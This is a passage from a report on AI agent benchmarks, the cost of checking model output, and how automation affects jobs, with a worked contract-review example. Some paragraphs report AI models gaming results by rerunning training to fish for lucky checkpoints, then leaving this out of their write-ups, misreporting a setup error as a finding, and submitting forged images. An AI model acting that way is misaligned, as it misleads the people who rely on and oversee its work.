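|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | 8.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 8.5% |

The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tests, and probably mostly from the choice of tasks. Kan and colleagues wanted a test that left room for future models to improve, and they describe the expertise needed to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. They also chose fields where they expect the strongest models to bring in the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. A score of 12% is therefore unsurprising on a test built to be this hard, and it does not show how much ordinary legal or financial work a model can do.

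Strict grading lowers the score further. Suppose a legal memo has to meet 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the grader gives credit for each requirement met, the model averages 95%. If the grader accepts only a perfect memo, it averages 36% (0.95²⁰). GDPx grades law and finance on the all-or-nothing rule by default, and at launch nearly every model scored zero in both. Kan and colleagues switch to partial credit to distinguish the models in these fields. A lawyer could still find a draft that scores zero useful, but would have to finish it.

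Some failures occur because safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Kan and colleagues point out that one can reasonably count these refusals as failures or leave the tasks out. A biologist who needs the work done has to count them, but someone who wants to know what the model can do should not.

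The amount of context matters too. An agent on APEX-Agents gets a defined task and the programs it needs. The research group Epoch AI instead tried models on its own staff's regular work, which includes finding the relevant background, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

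However, Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will keep failing the test no matter how much work they take over.

Familiar questions can raise a model's score. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, but 60.5% on Mercor's extended version with newly written questions. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen the public ones during training. In either case, the public score would have misled a firm whose own questions are new.

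### What the feasible tasks have in common

Four features bring a task within reach of a reasoning model. Its inputs are digital, so an agent can open everything it needs. It has many steps, where a lower error rate helps most. Someone or something can check the result, so developers can train on similar problems and the agent can test its own work. It depends little on unwritten context, such as what a client said on the phone or why the firm stopped using a certain clause.

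The next table applies these features to six kinds of office work.

| Field | Often feasible now | Not yet reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Tracing a liability cap through a contract and its schedules | Advising a client which risk is worth accepting |
| Finance | Building a valuation from published accounts | Deciding whether to believe the managers' forecast |
| Accounting | Matching payments to invoices across several files | Explaining a payment that only a former colleague understood |
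| Software | Checking whether the training of a model is going properly | Writing complex code to run a finished model |
| Administration | Filling in forms and updating customer records | Choosing which important client's meeting to move |
| Management | Carrying out a well-defined project under direction | Deciding which projects to start |

The pairs in law, finance and accounting are illustrations, though Mercor's scores suggest that the feasible task in each is realistic. The software pair comes from measurements at OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Both kinds of work are digital and testable, so a task can have all the features that suit it to a model and still be too hard.

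OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can handle administrative work such as online forms, customer records and calendars. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, measured 69% on a test of business workflows. At that rate, nearly one workflow in three goes wrong. An error is tolerable if someone notices it at once, but much less so if it stays in a customer's record for months.

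The management pair follows the division of labour in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In September the company announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Yet Udinmwen reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Both can be true because a system that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail many shorter ones.

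Unwritten context may become less of an obstacle. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou tested models on ten successive playthroughs of a board game. Three recent models, including Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially. A model that learns this way could pick up a firm's habits by working there. But a board game has fixed rules and shows the player how each attempt went, while a contract reviewer may wait years to learn that a clause was badly drafted.

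### Open-ended work: inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of work whose steps nobody can specify in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the paper describing that method. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

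GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method.

Both models nevertheless reported progress. When they were stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to do well. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly and Sol left them out. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

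Models also had difficulty carrying out the idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper but still did not match its results. Fable 5 did not match them either, even when the researchers gave it the full text. The test covered only one invention in one field, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have done. The result is still a reason not to infer that a model can run a research project from its high score on well-defined research tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also identifies creativity and judgement as the current limits, and leaves open how quickly better training could remove them.

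### How to judge a benchmark

When readers see a new score, they can check whether the test, like the job, includes finding out what the client wants. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a freelance project comes with a brief. A contract reviewer may get only a lease and a request to look it over, and then has to find out that the client plans to sublet, which changes which clauses matter. A test that states the purpose at the start doesn't measure this part of the work.

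Reasoning models can fail at tasks that require noticing and fixing mistakes. In one of Epoch's staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup. Tests that grade only the final answer can miss this kind of error if the result looks plausible, particularly when another model does the grading. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, according to 新智元. In one project, the model submitted forged images of a 3D design, and a reviewer could discover the forgery only by opening the design itself.

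When a model gets something wrong in an office, someone has to explain the error to the client, correct it and perhaps pay for the damage, whereas on all of these tests a wrong answer only lowers a score. A high score can't transfer that duty to the model, so people still have to decide who signs off the work and how much of it that person must read first.

The office of 100 contract reviewers could run a better test for its own purposes than any of these. It could give a model a sample of old contracts, with only the files and instructions the original reviewers had, and mix the model's analyses with the ones people wrote. A senior reviewer who doesn't know which is which would decide whether each could go to the client unchanged. Running the model several times on each contract would show whether its failures are scattered or always fall on the same kind of clause. The office should also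 record how long the senior reviewer takes to find and fix the faults, since it will have to pay for that time.

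## Comparing the model's full cost with the worker's

A model saves a firm money on a task only if running the model and checking its work cost less than having a person do the task by hand. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that this comparison decides when firms automate, however impressive the demonstration. The full cost of giving a task to a model has five parts:

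*cost with the model* = *m* + (*t* × *w*) + (*f* × *r*) + *s* + *d*

- *m* is the price of running the model.
- *t* is the number of hours a person spends checking the result, and *w* is what an hour of that person's time costs.
- *f* is the chance that the result fails the check, and *r* is the cost of redoing the work.
- *s* is the task's share of what the firm spent on setting up the system.
- *d* is the expected harm from errors that the checker misses.

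The firm compares this total with *h* × *w*, where *h* is the number of hours the task takes by hand. Together, *t* × *w* and *f* × *r* are the *checking cost*, the human time and money spent finding and repairing the model's errors.

### One contract analysis at $50 an hour

Suppose the office of 100 contract reviewers pays $50 for an hour of a reviewer's time, and analysing how the clauses of one contract interact takes an hour by hand. If we ignore the costs of set-up and missed errors for now, whether the model is cheaper depends on how hard its analysis is to check.

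| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $3 | $3 |
| Checking | 15 minutes: $12.50 | 45 minutes: $37.50 |
| Redoing failed work | 10% of $50: $5 | 30% of $50: $15 |
| **Total with the model** | **$20.50** | **$55.50** |
| By hand | $50 | $50 |

Using the model saves $29.50 on the contract that is easy to check but adds $5.50 to the cost of the one that is hard to check. Even if the run were free, the hard contract would cost $52.50 with the model, which is still more than the reviewer would cost. On the easy contract, the run could cost up to $32.50 before the reviewer became cheaper.

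A high failure rate does not rule a model out either. If 15 minutes of checking reliably catch the failures, a model that fails half the time costs $40.50 per analysis, still less than $50. The comparison depends mostly on whether checking takes much less time than doing the work. A bank reconciliation is quick to check because the two totals either match or don't. Checking a clause analysis may not save much time, because the reviewer has to follow the same chain of clauses to find out whether the model overlooked an exception.

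The office's three exposed tasks (reading, drafting and clause analysis) take up 28 of each reviewer's 40 hours. If every hour of that work follows the easy case, it needs 15 minutes of checking and an average of 6 minutes of redoing, so the 28 hours fall to 9.8. The other 12 hours, spent on client talks and decisions, don't change. The weekly caseload then takes 21.8 hours of human time instead of 40, and its cost falls from $2,000 to $1,174, including only $84 for the model.

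If all the exposed work followed the hard case instead, the same caseload would take 41.4 hours of human time and cost $2,154. A mixture is more likely. Suppose reading and drafting are easy to check but clause analysis is hard to check. It then makes sense to leave the analysis to the reviewers, and the caseload costs $1,469. The exposure score is still 70%, but using the model saves money on only 45% of the working week.

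Set-up costs add less to each task in a large office. The 100 reviewers do about 140,000 hours of exposed work in a 50-week year. If connecting the model to the firm's files costs $280,000, that adds $2 to each hour-long task in the first year. In an office with five reviewers, the same expense would add $40 per task and bring the easy case to $60.50. The model would then cost more than the reviewer until the office had spread the expense over several years.

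Missed errors can have a similar effect. If one analysis in 1,000 contains a mistake that gets past the checker and costs the firm $20,000, the expected harm is $20 per analysis. At two in 1,000, it is $40, which more than cancels the saving. Reviewers who work by hand also miss things, so a fair comparison counts only the extra harm. The extra harm is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, because few firms know how often their own staff make serious mistakes.

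### What a long run costs

Providers charge for models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses many more tokens than a chat model because it rereads its files and earlier steps each time it acts. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports a roughly thousandfold difference and says the same task can use 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. A firm that estimates a task's cost from a single trial run may therefore be badly wrong.

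A model's cost per hour of human work can also rise steeply as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that METR's time horizons leave out what each attempt costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. Others who have analysed METR's data find that the cost of a run, as a share of what a person would cost for the same task, has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Both findings can be right, because a model becomes expensive near the limit of what it can do, and its successor may do the same task cheaply a few months later.

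Fabrizio Serafini of the venture capital firm a16z gives a much lower estimate for 2026. He puts the cost of an agent that operates a computer at $6 to $8 an hour, according to 赵, in *Agent经济学拐点*. He compares this with about $10 an hour for outsourced staff in India and $30 to $45 for back-office staff in the United States. His firm invests in AI companies, and an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a worker's finished output. Serafini stresses that an agent with an 85% success rate still fails 15 tasks in 100. The agent's saving over Indian staff is small, which leaves little room for such failures. In the easy case above, a reviewer who cost $10 an hour would reduce the model's saving from $29.50 to $3.50.

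The Remote Labor Index gives a rough price for difficult work. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects acceptably, with a budget of up to $150 for each attempt. If it always spent the full $150, each acceptable project cost about $930, while the freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. The model's true cost may be well below $930, but this estimate leaves out the cost of having someone check which projects are acceptable.

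Some technology companies have already found that agents cost more than their staff. Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its employees did, and that Uber's engineers had used up the company's whole AI budget for 2026 by April. Neither case shows that the company lost money, because nobody has compared the bills with the value of the work. Both cases also involve some of the heaviest users, who may run several agents at once.

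Firms can often cut costs by choosing a cheaper model. *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI, Wharton and Accenture find* (Gerut, 2026) reports that most of the work companies want agents to do could run on cheaper models, although some companies use their most expensive model for everything. Switching helps most on long runs with little human involvement. In the contract office, a model at a tenth of the price would save $2.70 per analysis, but the saving would disappear if its weaker work took the reviewer three or four more minutes to check.

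People usually cost more than the model's tokens. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that, for a customer-service task at a bank, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running cost and tokens 20% to 25% (EconoTimes, *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs*, 2026). In the easy contract case, human time makes up 85%.

### Expected and measured savings in software

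Workers are poor judges of how much time a model saves them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

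Before starting, the programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%. In the contract office, the same error would mean that a worker reported saving $10 on a $50 task while the employer paid an extra $9.50.

The researchers looked for the lost time in screen recordings. With AI allowed, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and another 4% waiting for it. They also had to write instructions, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. A firm that applies the cost formula should therefore count the time people spend instructing the model as well as checking its output.

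The setting was hard for AI. These programmers knew their projects so well that a model could add little to their knowledge, and the projects were large, with strict standards and many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar or smaller projects. The programmers also used tools from early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models.

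METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% among the 10 programmers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% among the 47 new recruits (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long any one task had taken. METR considers the new estimates a likely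 lower bound and only weak evidence of the size of the change.

Other methods give higher numbers that are harder to interpret. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding and office agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

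The same problem appears when workers rate their own gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though nobody much needed the chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The sample was not representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

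Checking can also take more skill than the task seemed to require. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher, Hall, who had an agent update an old paper with new data. The agent collected the data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found that the agent had missed some of the data and coded some of it incorrectly. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone at PhD level. A firm in that position saves on drafting but must pay an expert's rate for the check. If the contract office's 15-minute check needs a senior reviewer at $100 an hour, the cost of the easy case rises from $20.50 to $33.

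### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the average time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under two.

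Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again, in a pilot with remote staff working flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna's quality measures from that first month, a satisfaction score and a resolution time, were weak evidence for a forecast of annual profit. A customer who gets a quick, polite but useless answer about a disputed payment may not complain until the next bill arrives, or may just stop using the service. This harm from uncaught errors is *d* in the cost formula, and it appears later than the saving on wages.

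Klarna only partly reversed course. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence that human agents were cheaper all along, but better evidence that a company can start cutting human service before it knows which customers still need it.

### Why firms adopt late

Even where the model's full cost is lower than the worker's, a firm may take years to adopt it. One obstacle is access to data. To analyse a lease, an agent needs to open the lease, the schedules and the earlier correspondence, and a law firm has to decide whether its clients' confidentiality terms allow that. The firm also has to set permissions so that the agent can see one client's files without seeing another's.

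An OpenAI study suggests that the workplace affects how much people use a model. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks before mid-June 2026. Fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only a model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the differences to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output.

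The comparison is suggestive, but OpenAI is an unusual employer. Its staff help build Codex, can use it as much as they like, and do a lot of the software work it suits best. All of the researchers were also employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which sells Codex.

The timing within OpenAI is more persuasive because the data follow the same departments over a few months. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they got from the two products, and a month later about 75%. Better tools played a part, but the company was also running training sessions and a campaign to bring Codex into everyday work. In June, Codex still produced only 1.9% of this text for the average legal user in other organisations.

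Reorganisation takes longer than training. Johnston and colleagues describe factories that replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor but kept the same layout. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory floor around the work. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly argues in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require "organizational adjustment", complementary investment and better skills. A contract office that has a model draft each analysis but keeps the same three rounds of approval is like the factories that changed only the motor. Changing office procedures costs less than moving factory machines, so the delay may be shorter this time.

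Liability holds firms back even where the model is good. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, scored 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much damage a failure would cause. Experts in law, ethics and management then rated the 34 activities in the validation sample on which four language models disagreed most about the risk. On average, the experts rated these activities as riskier than the models did, at 2.86 compared with 2.51 on a five-point scale. They described a lawsuit as different in kind from a business loss, and as a risk they would not accept in return for savings. Gao and Huang build this into their index by capping the automation score of any activity with a litigation risk at 0.3 out of 1. The cap is their assumption and is not based on data about what firms do.

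A firm also cannot know how long checking will take or how often the model will fail until it has tried the model on its own work, and by then the model may be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. An office that spent $280,000 building a system around the April model might have paid much less by waiting until autumn, so a manager can have good reason to delay even when the current model would save money.

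Some firms don't wait, and the gap between them and the rest is growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the 10% of its business customers with the heaviest use now generate 8.3 times as much text per active user as a typical customer, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. An industry average can therefore hide a few firms that have reorganised their work and many that have hardly begun.

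### Business demand and surveys of workers

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI published *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar of how business customers use its strongest reasoning models. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to these models per active business user grew by a factor of 3.5, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), while requests to all models grew by a factor of only 1.4. The strongest models' share of requests grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, and much of the increase came from people choosing a stronger model for requests they might have sent to a weaker one.

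Mokski and Sarkar also asked whether use grew fastest where the models had improved most. They measured improvement with OpenAI's GDPval test and compared it with the growth in the strongest models' share of use in 19 kinds of department. The correlation was 0.34, which means that gains on the benchmark account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the differences in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast use but don't capture many of the things that influence it.

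OpenAI designed the benchmark and has an interest in showing that businesses want its most expensive models. The growth in requests is probably real, since the company can count them directly. But customers pay for requests, and the study does not measure what they get in return. Where an employer pays a fixed fee per user, an extra request adds nothing to the bill, so a worker may use the strongest model for a two-line email.

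Data on Codex have a similar limit. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those hours from the text of the requests, so the figures don't show whether Codex did the tasks well.

In a survey reported in OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), workers at the company's business customers said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, or about three to five hours in a five-day week. But firms that have already bought the product are not typical, and the METR trial showed that even experts' estimates of time saved can be far off.

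Representative surveys, which choose their participants to match the whole workforce, remove the bias towards enthusiastic customers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes one that measures how American workers are adopting generative AI at work. An earlier representative survey, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), found much smaller time savings than OpenAI's. In November 2024, workers who used generative AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%.

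Models have improved a great deal in the two years since, so the figure is probably higher now. But workers estimated these time savings themselves, and an employer who pays for 40 hours gains from the two hours saved only if the worker spends them on something useful or the firm can get the same work done with fewer paid hours.

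## Working out what is left of the job

When a model takes over part of a job, the worker may spend the freed time on other tasks, or the firm may need fewer people to do them. An exposure score cannot distinguish these outcomes because it treats tasks as independent. Imas thinks that assumption is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. For example, if a programmer's code only partly works, the parts that work may be of little use.

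In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the observation that one bad step can ruin a product. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this kind of production, doing any step better makes the other steps more valuable. David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, the steps people still do gain in value.

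### Four tasks and one worker

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turn this idea into a model of a single job:

1. The job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks: *output* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.
2. The quality of a task done by hand rises in proportion to the time the worker spends on it.
3. The worker has a fixed number of hours and, because the tasks are equally demanding, divides them equally.
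4. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality. The worker then divides the same hours among the remaining tasks.

Suppose a job has four equal tasks and the worker does each at a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The firm automates two of them at quality *q*. The worker now has twice as much time for each of the other two, and their quality doubles. Output becomes *q* × *q* × 2 × 2 = 4*q*², which is more than 1 whenever *q* is above 0.5. A machine that does its two tasks 60% as well as the worker did would still raise output by 44%.

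Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The table shows the output of the same job for machines of different quality.

| Tasks automated | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.19 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| Two | 1.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 | 5.76 |
| Three | 0.50 | 2.05 | 4.00 | 6.91 |
| All four (no worker) | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.07 |

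The gain from automating one task depends on which others the firm has already automated. Suppose the machines match the worker's original quality (*q* = 1) and each costs as much as 1.45 units of output. Automating one task adds 1.37 units, so the firm loses money. Automating two adds 3 units at a cost of 2.90, for a small profit. The firm will therefore automate both tasks or neither, and a small fall in the machines' price can lead it to reorganise half the job at once.

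The model's optimistic result depends heavily on its second assumption, that twice the time gives twice the quality. If doubling the time raises quality by only 41%, output is about 2*q*² and the machines need a quality of at least 0.71. If extra time does not improve the remaining tasks, output is *q*² and the machines have to outperform the worker. A lawyer may well give better advice after spending more time thinking about a case, but a clerk who takes twice as long to approve an invoice probably adds nothing.

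Multiplication also lets excellent work on one task make up for poor work on another, since 2 × 0.5 is 1. Many jobs do not allow this. If a wrong figure ruins a report no matter how well the analyst writes the conclusions, the worst task sets the quality of the whole report, so two tasks done at 0.5 would hold output at 0.5.

The model also leaves out the time people spend checking the machines' work. If checking takes a quarter of the time each automated task used to take, the worker has 1.75 times as long for each remaining task, and the required machine quality is 0.57. If checking takes three-quarters of that time, the required quality is 0.8.

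Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. They also show that a worker's income can rise under partial automation. But the number of workers a firm employs depends on how much more its customers buy, as well as on output per worker.

### When the last task goes

In the bottom row of the table, all four tasks are automated, so the worker has none left to concentrate on. If the machines match the worker's original quality, automating the fourth task cuts output from 4 to 1, but the firm no longer pays the wage. The firm keeps the worker as long as the lost output and the rent of a fourth machine would cost more than that wage.

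Up to a point, better machines make this last worker more valuable. At a machine quality of 1.2, the firm would lose 4.84 units of output without the worker, compared with 3 units at a quality of 1. The machines would need a quality above 4 to produce more alone than with the worker. Cheap machines could still end the job much earlier, because a firm can run a fully automated system many times over without paying another wage. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to employing them also improves.

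Imas argues that jobs made up of few tasks are at greater risk. If a model takes over one of a job's 20 tasks, the firm still needs someone for the other 19, but automating the only task in a job eliminates the job. Firms also have more reason to invest in automation that eliminates a job than in automation that removes only part of it. Suppose, for example, that automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the last task left in a job, the firm saves the worker's whole wage, but if it is one of 20, the worker stays on the payroll. He therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly just drive, than about management consultants, although consultants rank higher on exposure indices.

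The second reason is strongest where a firm cannot pool the time it saves. A truck still needs a driver if software does 5% of the driver's work. But in an office of 100 people with the same job, software that saves each person 5% of their week frees up the equivalent of five people's time. The office can then cut staff without automating anyone's job completely.

Counting a job's tasks from O\*NET is also hard, because its lists are about equally long however varied the work is. The useful number is how many different tasks a person would still have to do if a model took over the main one.

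A reader replying to Imas accepts the model but draws a gloomier conclusion about jobs with many tasks, warning white-collar workers that they will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". If firms invest in automation mainly when a single remaining task keeps them from saving the whole wage, little may change until other companies have developed ways to automate 19 of a job's 20 tasks. The job then effectively has one task left and may disappear almost overnight.

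Two other models predict sudden change for different reasons. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore has little effect on output, but automating the rest has a larger effect. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the order of the steps matters because an AI system helps more when it can do several neighbouring steps in one run. Improving the system may therefore bring little benefit until it can link those steps.

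These results are theoretical, and none gives a date. But they weaken the common argument that an occupation must be safe because its employment and pay have held up through several years of AI progress. The O-ring model predicts rising pay both for a job that will keep its last human task and for one that is about to lose it.

### Exposure across the whole job or in a few tasks

Some evidence suggests that workers do shift their time as these models assume. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied how American firms used AI from 2010 to 2023. They searched résumés for employees who had built AI applications, extracted what each application did, and compared it with the O\*NET tasks of the firm's other jobs. They then calculated the average exposure of each job's tasks in each firm and how concentrated that exposure was in a few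 of them.

A job's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between jobs), and rose by about 7.5% when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. A job that made up 10% of a firm's staff would shrink to about 8.6% in the first case and grow to about 10.8% in the second.

Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer-service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks, with software that files expense reports. An employee who no longer files expenses can spend the time on other work. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use automatic telephone exchanges to make the same comparison. The exchanges took over nearly everything an operator did, leaving few other tasks to move to. This is compatible with Imas's argument about jobs with few tasks, since concentrated exposure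 helps workers who have plenty of other tasks.

Firms do not adopt AI at random, so simply comparing firms could confuse AI's effects with those of whatever led a firm to adopt it. To address this, Hampole and colleagues looked at the universities where each firm had traditionally hired. If those universities later produced more AI specialists, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons largely unrelated to its own prospects. The estimates above come from this method.

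Within firms, employment in well-paid, highly exposed jobs fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed jobs. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and already employed more of these workers, which slightly more than offset the fall. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2% of their share of employment over five years.

The data largely come from before generative AI, when most applications did one thing, such as predicting which customers would leave. This matters for the result on concentration because a reasoning model can read, draft and analyse, which spreads exposure across a job. In the invented contract office, adding clause analysis raised the reviewers' exposure and left them fewer other tasks to move to. By these estimates, both changes would tend to reduce employment.

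### Whether the easy or the expert tasks go

Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks and still change in opposite ways. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise that the remaining tasks require. In their model, each worker must do every task that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation. If software removes the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay tends to rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, which tends to lower pay and increase employment.

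Accounting clerks followed the first path and inventory clerks the second. Thompson also cites taxi drivers in MIT Sloan's account of the research. Knowing the streets used to set a good driver apart. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which brought in many more drivers and lowered their pay.

*Expertise* tests the theory on 303 American occupations. Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is from the words in its official description, rather than from anyone's opinion of the work. Words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, count as signs of expertise. Autor and Thompson then matched descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

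In occupations where the required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, whatever the expertise involved. A model that takes over an occupation's expert tasks can therefore open the occupation to more people while reducing the amount of work in it, and the theory alone does not predict which effect will be larger.

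Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment among accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them, rather than because qualified people were scarce. The wage and employment changes are also relative to the average for the whole economy and took place over four decades, so they are a poor guide to what will happen to an occupation in the next two years.

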